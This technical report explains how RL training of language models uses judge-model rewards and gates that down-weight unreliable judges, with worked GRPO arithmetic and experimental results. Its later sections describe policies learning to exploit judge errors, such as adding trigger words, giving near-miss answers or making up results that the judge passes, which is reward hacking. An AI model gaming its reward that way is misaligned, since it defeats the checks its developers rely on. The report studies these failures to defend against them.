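# Switching off or down-weighting unreliable judge rewards in reinforcement learning

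## Judge rewards in reinforcement learning and what a gate does

Reinforcement learning scores a language model's responses and updates the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. For many tasks, the score comes from a second model, called the judge. Judges make mistakes, and two judges often score the same response differently. Some training methods therefore measure how reliable a judge's scores are and use a rule, called a gate, to remove the doubtful ones or reduce their influence.

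### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy generates several responses (also called rollouts or completions) to each prompt in a batch, with some randomness so that they differ. The responses to one prompt form a group. A program or a judge scores every response. The training software converts the scores into advantages, one per response, and adjusts the policy so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

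Reinforcement learning can require scoring hundreds or thousands of responses at each step. To train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions at every step, or 512 in total, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used 64 prompts with 32 responses each, so their judge had to score 2,048 responses before every update.

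Both teams computed advantages with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. In its usual form, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give in their survey of scoring errors, the advantage of response i is:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a judge gives four responses the scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.4, and they differ from it by 0.5, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The squares of these differences average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3 and the advantages are 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1.00. *FairJudge* (2026) defines the standard deviation this way, dividing the sum of squares by the number of responses. Some software divides by one less, which would make the top advantage 1.44. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of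 divisor among the things that affect the estimate.

Every token of a response receives that response's advantage. Clipping limits the update by removing the incentive to move a token's probability far in a single step, and a penalty usually discourages the policy from drifting away from a frozen reference copy.

Because GRPO compares responses only within a group, even a poor response is reinforced if its reward is above the group's mean. If the judge in the example had also given the first response 0.3, the two middle responses would have moved from −0.33 to +0.58 with no change to their text, so one wrong score can misdirect a whole group. Two other properties matter for gates. A group whose responses all have the same reward produces no update, since every distance from the mean is zero. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number also changes nothing (apart from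 the effect of ε), because the distances from the mean and the standard deviation scale by the same factor.

### Scores from rules and scores from judges

When a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the key or running code against tests, the reward is rule-based. DeepSeek used such rules for mathematics, coding and logic, and kept learned reward models out of those domains because it had seen policies exploit them in large training runs. But rules can't determine whether a letter is tactful or medical advice is suitably cautious, and a crude check can misjudge even a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that a string-matching program may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. For general prompts, DeepSeek therefore trained reward models on preferences between pairs of responses. Other teams prompt an existing language model to grade responses. This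 report calls both kinds of model judges, and the score they give for meaning or quality a semantic reward.

With the simplest prompt, the judge scores a response from 1 to 10. A rubric splits that judgment into separate criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models use reference answers to write a checklist of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. Each criterion's label determined its weight: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. The judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric had one essential, one important and one optional criterion, a response that missed only the important one would earn (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.65.

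Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single score. This version did best overall. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it brought relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The HealthBench figure deserves some caution because gpt-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the results. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key.

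A rubric can also average out some of a judge's errors. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors on separate criteria are independent and equally large, using ten equally weighted criteria instead of one cuts the variance of the total error to a tenth. Errors shared by all the criteria, such as a bias toward long answers, do not average out. Their judge also sees the source passage behind each question, which serves as a rough answer key that the policy never sees.

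Even with a fixed rubric, the choice of judge can substantially affect the results of training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with five different judges and identical rubrics. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on the English part of HealthBench, against 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst policies was about half of the best policy's gain over the untrained model.

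Many training runs use both sorts of reward, and the simplest way to combine them is to add them. DeepSeek did this for general prompts, adding the reward model's score to a rule-based reward for correct format. Addition can cause problems, however. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes a training method that discards any group in which all responses are right or all are wrong, since such a group offers no contrast in correctness. Adding a judge's score from 1 to 5 before this filter would make those groups look varied and let them pass, so the method calls the judge only after filtering. A judge's scores can also vary too little, with nearly every response getting the same mark. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a score which is constant within a group adds nothing to the ranking from the rule-based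 reward.

Other designs let the judge affect the reward only in certain cases. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a search agent, checks each answer with a rule first and uses a judge only when the rule is inconclusive, for instance when an answer uses another name for the same thing. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which trains a corporate assistant, keeps a rule-based reward and uses a reward model to penalize responses that are formally valid but poor. The threshold for each prompt is the average score of eight responses from a much larger model.

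### The gate

A gate adds one factor to the sum of the two rewards:

total reward = rule-based reward + g × weight × semantic reward

The designer chooses the weight based on how much quality should count alongside correctness. The factor g, between 0 and 1, reflects how reliable the judge has proved to be. When g is 1, the semantic reward counts in full, and when g is 0, the policy learns from the rule alone. Agreement between judges is a common signal for setting g because low agreement points to a noisy reward, as *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) argues. A gate that allows only 0 and 1 is a mask, and it needs a threshold for switching between them. Down-weighting uses the values in between.

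Under GRPO, halving g often does not halve the judge's influence, though it looks from the formula as if it should. Suppose the four semantic scores from before are given a weight of 0.5. In one case, the first two responses pass the rule-based check and earn 1, while the other two earn 0. In the second case, all four pass.

| g | Advantages when two pass and two fail | Advantages when all four pass |
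|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23, 0.74, −0.90, −1.07 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.13, 0.86, −0.95, −1.04 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In a mixed group, the gate works as intended: lowering g shrinks the differences that the judge introduced among the passing responses. When all four responses pass, the judge is the only source of variation, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels g. Even a g of 0.01 would leave those advantages almost unchanged. The same holds for any prompt without a rule-based reward, which is where judges matter most. There, a factor shared by the whole group masks the judge's reward if it is zero and otherwise has almost no effect.

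*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related case in which adding a bonus for agreement to a right-or-wrong reward had no effect in a real training run. The bonus could narrow or widen the gap between right and wrong responses but never reverse it, and after normalization the advantages depended only on how many of the four samples were right.

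One remedy is to normalize each reward separately within the group, then weight and add the results. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses this method, called GDPO, to train a judge on several rewards at once. GDPO then normalizes again across the whole batch, so a group with a small g still has less effect on the update than other groups. Another remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does.

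A gate can act at three levels, and the differences are partly a matter of this arithmetic.

When a gate acts on single responses, g varies within the group. A mask at this level should not set the doubtful score to zero, because zero counts as a low score. If the judge's marks are the only reward and the 0.9 in the example becomes 0, the best-rated response becomes the worst, with an advantage of −1.35. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues instead replace a response's reward when two judges disagree strongly about it, using the mean reward of the remaining responses, which is 0.23 in the example. The masked response then has an advantage of exactly zero, and the other three, now compared only with one another, get 0.82, 0.82 and −1.63. Liu and colleagues also tried a form of down-weighting, in which a judge that spreads its probability over several marks counts for less in the average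 of the two judges.

When a gate applies to a whole group, every response to a prompt shares one g, and the natural use is to drop prompts on which the judge is unreliable. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes the closest established practice, dynamic sampling, in which the training software discards a group whose responses all earned the same reward and draws another. This also masks whole groups, but it checks only whether the rewards differ, so groups that a judge scored at random would pass.

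A gate on a whole reward term applies a single g to everything the judge scores during a stretch of training. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a gate for agents that work through long tasks. Its extra signal comes from a learned predictor of task success rather than a judge, but the same kind of gate can be applied to a judge. At each stage of training, the method measures how far the predictor's squared error falls below that of a constant guess at the average success rate, and how much of the variation in outcomes the predictor explains. Each measure gives a number between 0 and 1, and g is their product, so if either is zero, the extra signal is removed and ordinary training continues. The gate multiplies an advantage rather than a raw reward, so it avoids the cancellation shown in the table.

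DeepSeek used a cruder switch that followed a schedule and didn't measure the judge's reliability. The last stage of training R1 ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek turned on the preference-based reward only for the final 400 because its developers found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

### Gating the judge and gating the response

"Gate" can also mean a check on the response itself. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of gate in a method called rubric-gated GRPO. The main reward measures how probable the policy's reasoning makes a reference answer, with extra weight on the tokens that depend most on that reasoning. Such a reward can rank the responses in a group even when all of them are bad, and GRPO would then reinforce the least bad. The gate therefore checks the final answers against a few essential criteria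 and rejects the whole group if it falls short. The method outperformed the baselines on four datasets.

This gate checks whether the responses are good enough to learn from. In this method, the verdicts on the criteria come from the reference policy that training already uses, with no outside judge, and no step tests whether they are right. Training therefore loses any good group that the check wrongly fails and counts in full any bad group that it wrongly passes. A gate on the judge checks only whether the score is trustworthy, not how good the response is, so it may throw out an excellent response along with a terrible one. A training run can use both gates, and there is good reason to do so when the response gate relies on a judge, since its accept-or-reject decisions are only as sound as that judge's verdicts.

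A reliable judge can still apply a bad rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways that training on rubrics goes wrong. In the first, the training judge credits criteria that a panel of three stronger judges rejects. In the second, the rubric is flawed, so even strong judges who follow it prefer responses that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall. A gate on the judge can catch the first problem, but a gate based on agreement between judges may miss the second, because the judges may all apply the flawed rubric in the same way and leave the reward at full weight.

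## What scoring errors do to the policy update

A wrong score affects training only by changing the advantages computed from it. Its effect depends on whether the judge scores pass/fail or on a graded scale, how spread out the other scores in the group are, and whether the errors are random.

### Random errors on a pass/fail reward

Suppose a judge gives each response 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A bad response then earns, on average, the false-positive rate, and a good one earns one minus the false-negative rate. If the true reward is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, a single formula covers both cases:

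expected observed reward = false-positive rate + J × true reward

Here J is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, build their analysis on this model. The false-positive rate is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average:

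expected (observed reward − group average) = J × (true reward − true group average)

Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones, so its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50. Right answers received an average reward of 0.838 and wrong ones 0.336, a gap about half as large as a perfect judge would give.

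With such a judge, most of the rewards can go to wrong answers. If the policy gets a problem right 5% of the time, only 12% of the passes go to right answers. Training still favours right answers on average, because a right answer is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes how much of the training signal is lost to scoring errors. In a large group, the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. When half the answers are right, the MATH-500 judge gives a gap of 1.02, about half the 2.00 a perfect judge would give. When only 5% are right, the gap is 1.04, less than a quarter of the perfect judge's 4.59, because false positives outnumber the right answers. When 5% are right in groups of eight, the loss is smaller, with about 39% of the signal remaining.

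Scoring errors also produce updates where there should be none. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, a perfect judge fails them all and the group has no effect on the policy. The MATH-500 judge would pass some and fail others in 96% of such groups, and GRPO would then reinforce wrong answers picked at random. These effects tend to cancel over many groups, but they make each update noisier.

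### The direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this arithmetic to a whole training run. Their analysis is a mean-field one, meaning that it replaces the randomness of individual groups with the average update. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a bad response to a prompt. In the simplest version of the model, it changes as follows:

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

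Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of the update. If J is positive, p falls and the policy learns. If J is zero, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts. If J is negative, bad responses pass more often than good ones, so training makes the policy worse. This would happen with a judge that has a 60% false positive rate and a 50% false negative rate. When Rad and colleagues injected random errors into the rewards for a coding task, accuracy changed as the model predicts.

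The result rests on several assumptions:

- The chance of an error depends only on whether the response is good or bad.
- The updates are small, and the policy has just generated the responses they use.
- The policy already produces a good response some of the time, since training cannot reinforce what it never samples.
- No penalty holds the policy close to a reference model.

The first assumption is doubtful even for simple checkers. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) sampled 24,998 groups of eight maths answers from a small Qwen model and scored them with rule-based checkers. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. Eight such errors average out no better than 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics. Part of the correlation may arise because some prompts are harder than others, an effect Xin did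 not separate out. Either way, a judge with a good J overall may have a poor one on certain prompts. The J for each prompt is what matters, because GRPO compares responses only within a prompt.

The policy can also learn at different speeds from two judges with the same J, because σ depends on the kind of error. Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10% of the time and two judges each have a J of 0.3. The first judge's only error is failing 70% of good responses, and the second's is passing 70% of bad ones. In groups of eight, the expected advantage gap is 0.76 with the first judge and 0.60 with the second. In very large groups, it is 1.76 and 0.68. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives at this solve rate, although J gives both equal weight.

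When J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate." They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. By their formulas, the delay grows toward the end of training. Without false negatives, the remaining error eventually shrinks with the inverse square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps cut it a hundredfold. If there are any false negatives, the same increase cuts it only tenfold.

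Whether training ends in the "same place" also depends on the last assumption in the list. With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the policy settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to the reference model. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. The experiments in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* also cast doubt on the idea, since the accuracy gap on school maths problems persisted under substantially more compute.

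### Noise in graded scores

Many judges grade on a scale, and J does not apply directly to them. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, treat such a score as the response's true quality plus random noise. A response's distance from the group average then has two parts:

observed distance = true distance + (noise in its own score − average noise in the group)

An error shared equally by the whole group cancels out. If a judge scores every response to a prompt two points too high, the advantages don't change, as long as no score hits the top of the scale.

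The remaining noise dilutes the signal. If it is independent of quality, the variance of the observed scores is the true variance plus the noise variance. The covariance between observed and true scores is just the true variance, because the noise contributes nothing to it. Dividing that covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

correlation between observed and true advantage = √(true variance / total variance)

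Suppose the responses to a prompt differ in true quality with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.10. The variance in true quality is 0.0025 and the total variance in the scores is 0.0125, so quality accounts for a fifth of the total. The correlation between the scores and true quality is therefore √0.2, or about 0.45.

The table shows how the correlation changes with the noise when the true spread stays at 0.05. It also gives the chance that an advantage has the correct sign in a group of eight. The third column uses a formula from Zheng and colleagues for a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the mean. The last column averages over all responses and also assumes that true quality is normally distributed.

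| Noise spread | Correlation | Correct sign, one standard deviation from the mean | Correct sign, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.89 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 70% | 65% |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 61% | 58% |

A noise spread of 0.10 is realistic for a hard judging task. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes and produced 55 versions of each, changing the wording, order or layout but not the content. Three language models then scored the versions from 1 to 10. For medium and good plans serving eight travellers, the scores for versions of the same plan had an average variance of 1.10, which is a spread of about one point, or 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two travellers, the spread was about 0.09. Scores may vary less on simpler tasks, but the responses in a training group always differ in wording, so some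 of this noise is likely to reach the advantages.

### Full-sized updates from equally good responses

Noise does the most damage when the responses in a group differ little in quality. Suppose four equally good responses receive 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68. The standard deviation is 0.014, and dividing by it gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 would give the same advantages. After normalization, the squares of a group's advantages add up to the number of responses (apart from the effect of ε), however close together the scores were. This means that when the responses are equally good, noise determines the entire update.

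The problem can therefore get worse as the policy improves, even if the judge stays the same. If training makes the responses to a prompt more alike, so that the true spread in the earlier example falls from 0.05 to 0.02, the correlation drops from 0.45 to 0.20. The observed spread falls only from 0.112 to 0.102. The two groups look similar from their scores alone, so a gate needs a separate estimate of the judge's noise to tell them apart.

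Pass/fail rewards limit this amplification because one differing verdict already makes a sizeable spread. In a group of eight, any nonzero standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it enlarges distances two to three times. Graded scores have no such lower limit. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training models to recommend items, describes an extreme case. Its reward is the share of people who named the recommended item. If one response matches an item named by only one person out of 40 and the others match nothing, that response gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named its item. One training run with this reward diverged, but another, which also controlled for length, trained normally, so the extreme case need not be typical.

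Dr. GRPO skips the division, so it would give the four responses above advantages of 0.02, 0, 0 and −0.02. Nearly tied groups then have little influence compared with groups that have real differences. Within a group, however, the advantages still reflect noise and quality in the same proportion. The division is also useful because it gives more weight to prompts that the policy almost always or almost never solves, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

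### How one wrong score spreads

So far, the noise has been similar for every response. A single large error works differently because it changes the average and standard deviation that all the responses share. Suppose five responses have true qualities from 0.2 to 0.6, and the judge scores them all correctly except the worst, which it scores 1.0.

| True quality | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
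| Advantage with correct scores | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Advantage when the first response gets 1.0 | 1.82 | −1.08 | −0.66 | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The error of 0.8 raises the group average by a fifth of that amount, from 0.40 to 0.56. The second-best response now falls below average, so training makes it less likely. The best response keeps about an eighth of its original advantage, and training reinforces the worst response most.

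Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out the general case. An error of size Δ in one of G scores moves the average by Δ/G. As a positive error grows, the advantage of the wrongly scored response approaches √(G − 1), and every other advantage approaches −1/√(G − 1). In a group of eight, those limits are 2.65 and −0.38. The correctly scored responses end up with nearly the same advantage, so the policy can no longer learn from the group which of them is better. Even on a bounded scale, an error can have nearly this effect if it is large compared with the spread of the other scores. If the others all lie within 0.02 of one another, an error of 0.5 brings the advantages very close to their limits.

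Replacing the average with the median would stop the outlier from shifting the centre, but Li and colleagues prove that this is not enough when all the responses still share one divisor. If the divisor grows with the error, dividing by it still shrinks the differences among the correct scores towards zero, and if it doesn't, the advantage of the wrongly scored response grows without limit. Leaving the wrong score out of both the average and the standard deviation avoids the problem if the gate can identify that score.

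### Sign flips

The sign of an advantage determines whether training makes a response more or less likely, so a change of sign is more serious than a change of size. In the table of five responses, the error flips the sign for the worst and second-best responses. The four correctly scored responses stay in the right order, so checking only their ranking would not reveal the error.

For this reason, *AgentOmnia* (2026), a report by Huawei Cloud's post-training team, includes sign flips among its tests for choosing a reward model. The test compares advantages computed from the reward model's scores with those computed from trusted scores. It measures how often the reward model turns a truly negative advantage positive, and how often it turns a truly positive one negative. The team subtracts each error rate from one and takes a weighted harmonic mean of the results, which stays closer to the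 lower value than an ordinary average would. With equal weights, error rates of 10% and 40% give 0.72.

Flipping the signs of even a small share of advantages can lower accuracy. In *MC-GRPO*, Kim (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school maths problems in groups of eight and reversed the signs of randomly chosen advantages. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4%. In the table for graded scores, 35% of signs are wrong at a noise spread of 0.10, but that figure is not directly comparable with Kim's 5%. Judge noise mostly flips the small advantages of responses close to the group average, while Kim's random choice also reversed large ones.

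Rule-based scoring produces far fewer disagreements of this kind. Xin compared four configurations of rule-based checkers and found that any two gave opposite signs to at most 0.18% of responses, and that at most 0.83% of groups contained such a disagreement. These figures measure only agreement between the checkers, so they don't include mistakes that all four share.

### Errors that depend on the response

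These calculations all assume that errors are random given a response's true quality. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such noise with systematic errors, which depend on the content of the response. A judge might pass any answer that contains a certain phrase, or reject correct answers in a certain format. The policy can learn to trigger the first error and avoid the second, so the error rates change during training.

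A judge's J can therefore start high and fall during training. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it passes every response containing one particular phrase, and that 1% of bad responses contain the phrase. Its false-positive rate is 1% and its J is 0.99. But the only bad responses that pass are those with the phrase, so training favours the phrase. Once half of the bad responses contain it, J is 0.50. If all of them do, every response passes, J is zero and the judge's score no longer affects the policy.

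The formula for graded scores fails in the same way. Random noise pushes the policy in different directions from one group to the next, and much of it cancels over time. A judge that gives longer answers higher marks pushes the policy in the same direction every time, so the policy learns to write longer answers even if the bias is small compared with the noise. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. Egashira and colleagues found that such errors can stall training or make it collapse, even when the false-positive rate starts very low.

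## When noisy rewards slow training, and when they make it collapse

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that how often errors occur matters less than whether they are random or systematic and, if systematic, whether the policy can exploit them. Systematic errors that the policy cannot exploit tend to reduce accuracy without dominating training.

Egashira and colleagues sort the results of training with noisy rewards into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delayed run, accuracy rises more slowly than with correct rewards but ends at about the same level. In a plateau it levels off lower, and in a collapse it falls, sometimes to almost zero. Most of the experiments below use a task with a trustworthy check, such as unit tests, add errors to the training reward, then score the trained policy with the original check.

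### Random errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests the program passed, with a fixed penalty if the response contained no code block. Each time a problem came up, they added noise with a set probability by flipping every test result for all 16 responses.

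With correct rewards, the policy averaged 0.890 on 90 validation problems late in training. Flipping the rewards in up to 20% of groups kept the average within 1 percentage point of that, and flipping 30% lowered it by 2.0 points. Beyond 30% the losses grew quickly, with a run's best score falling by 8 points at 40% and by 30 points at 50%. Each noise level had only three to six runs, so the true losses could be somewhat larger. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

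At the same rate, flips did more damage when they were applied to responses one at a time. The table shows the best validation score at a 10% noise rate for Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which come from different developers.

| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All tests for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
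| All tests for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one response | 0.854 | 0.875 |

For both models, separate flips lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, compared with at most 1.4 points for flips shared by the group. Many of these settings had only one or two runs.

The error rate is 10% in every noisy row, so J is always 0.8 and cannot explain the difference. Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage exactly, so the average update keeps its direction and shrinks to 80% of its size. Separate flips also change the order of responses within a group and create updates where there should be none. If all 16 programs are correct, a whole-group flip gives them all zero reward, so the group still produces no update. Flipping responses separately at 10% would mark at least one correct program as wrong in 81% of such groups. All-correct groups become more common as the policy improves,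 so the damage probably grows late in training. A judge that scores each response in a separate call is likely to make this more harmful kind of error.

Other experiments used heavier noise. Gupta and Joshi cite Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Accuracy on MATH-500 still reached 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 50% flipped, J was zero and the policy did not learn. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst.

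Random errors also reduced accuracy more in some models than in others. When Egashira and colleagues randomly marked half of the correct answers wrong in arithmetic experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lost 1.5 points of final accuracy and OLMo3-7B lost 13.5. El Mansouri and colleagues saw losses from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes over the data, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model and without the usual clipping. According to Gupta and Joshi, restoring the clipping raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the training set-up accounts for part of the loss.

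The type of error also matters. In the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, the policy scored 20.8 with correct rewards. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Some results seem to show that policies can learn from rewards that contain no information. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to clipping or to the strength of the starting model.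 A good result with Qwen on an old mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence that other policies would tolerate the same noise, and 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

### Wrong labels that stay wrong

Flipped rewards can average out if the flips are redrawn each time a problem comes up. In the MBPP runs, each problem came up about 33 times over 260 steps, so at a noise rate of 10%, the reward pushed the policy the wrong way about three times and the right way about 30 times. A mistake in an answer key doesn't average out, because it pushes the policy the wrong way every time.

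Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested such mistakes. They started with a published set of mathematics problems deliberately paired with wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, which had made earlier training on this set look more successful than it should have. They removed those and trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems with GRPO.

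When every label was wrong, the policy scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. At 100%, the policy did no better than one rewarded for any answer in the required format, so any gain over the untrained model probably had little to do with mathematics.

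The policy trained on wrong labels also scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. With half the labels wrong, five modified versions of GRPO, including one that was given the true noise rate, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct labels.

The policy could exploit these labels to some extent, although Gupta and Joshi class them as errors that it cannot exploit. The labels were wrong answers that the policy already tended to give, and it earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct labels. But it could not use the same exploit on new questions, because the wrong answer to one problem earns no reward on the next. That may be why accuracy fell but did not collapse.

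Random labels did more harm. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random whole numbers, the policy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. The J formula correctly predicts the decline, since a right answer almost never matches a random label while a wrong one occasionally does, so J is slightly negative. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns each chance match into a large update.

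Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels.

Some systematic errors do almost no harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhang in which incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs. This raised training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20, and the policy did not produce more of the wrongly accepted programs over 800 steps.

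### Errors the policy can exploit

Egashira and colleagues compared all these kinds of error on one task, adding and subtracting several decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, introducing a different error into the reward each time. The table shows the share of 500 new questions the models answered correctly.

| Error in the training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
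|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Half of wrong answers pass at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Right answers fail if they use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Wrong answers pass if within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Any response with word A passes | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Any response with word B passes | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The false negatives did little harm because the policies learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a rule that rejected every right answer in English only delayed Qwen, which switched to Chinese. But if a judge rejects every right answer in a whole subject, the policy cannot avoid the false negatives by changing how it answers, so it learns nothing from training on that subject.

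The policies learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the judge passed near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about step 50, so nearly all responses in a group had the same reward and learning stalled. When the judge passed near misses on only one side of the true value, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policies finished with lower accuracy than under the original rule, especially OLMo. A plausible reason is that the one-sided rule kept pushing the policies to guess too high or too low.

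Words A and B had such different effects because of the kinds of responses they appeared in. Responses with word A usually contained sound working, and the policy could add the word and still solve the problem. Word B was associated with skipping the arithmetic and making up a result, so rewarding the word made the policy do this more often.

To measure this link, the researchers defined the conditional advantage of a feature as the average advantage, under correct rewards, of the responses that contain it. A positive value means the feature tends to accompany right answers. They then trained about 60 more policies, each with a different short phrase as the trigger. Two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14 and −0.13. The first appeared in 5.9% of responses before training, and the policy reached an accuracy of 0.89, close to that of a clean run. The second appeared in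 12.8%, and accuracy fell to 0.02. Another phrase had a conditional advantage of +0.27 and appeared in 12.1% of responses, and accuracy plateaued at 0.68.

At the start of the training that collapsed to 0.02, the judge passed every right answer and at most about one in six wrong ones, which puts its J above 0.8. Random errors did far less harm on the same task, even with a lower J of 0.5.

An exploitable error can become harmless without disappearing entirely. When word B earned an undeserved pass only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped using the word and learned almost normally. A gate that catches only some of the exploited scores may therefore still help a great deal, though no experiment here tested such a gate. When a correct check replaced the faulty one on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed.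 Preventing the collapse required the correct check on every second step.

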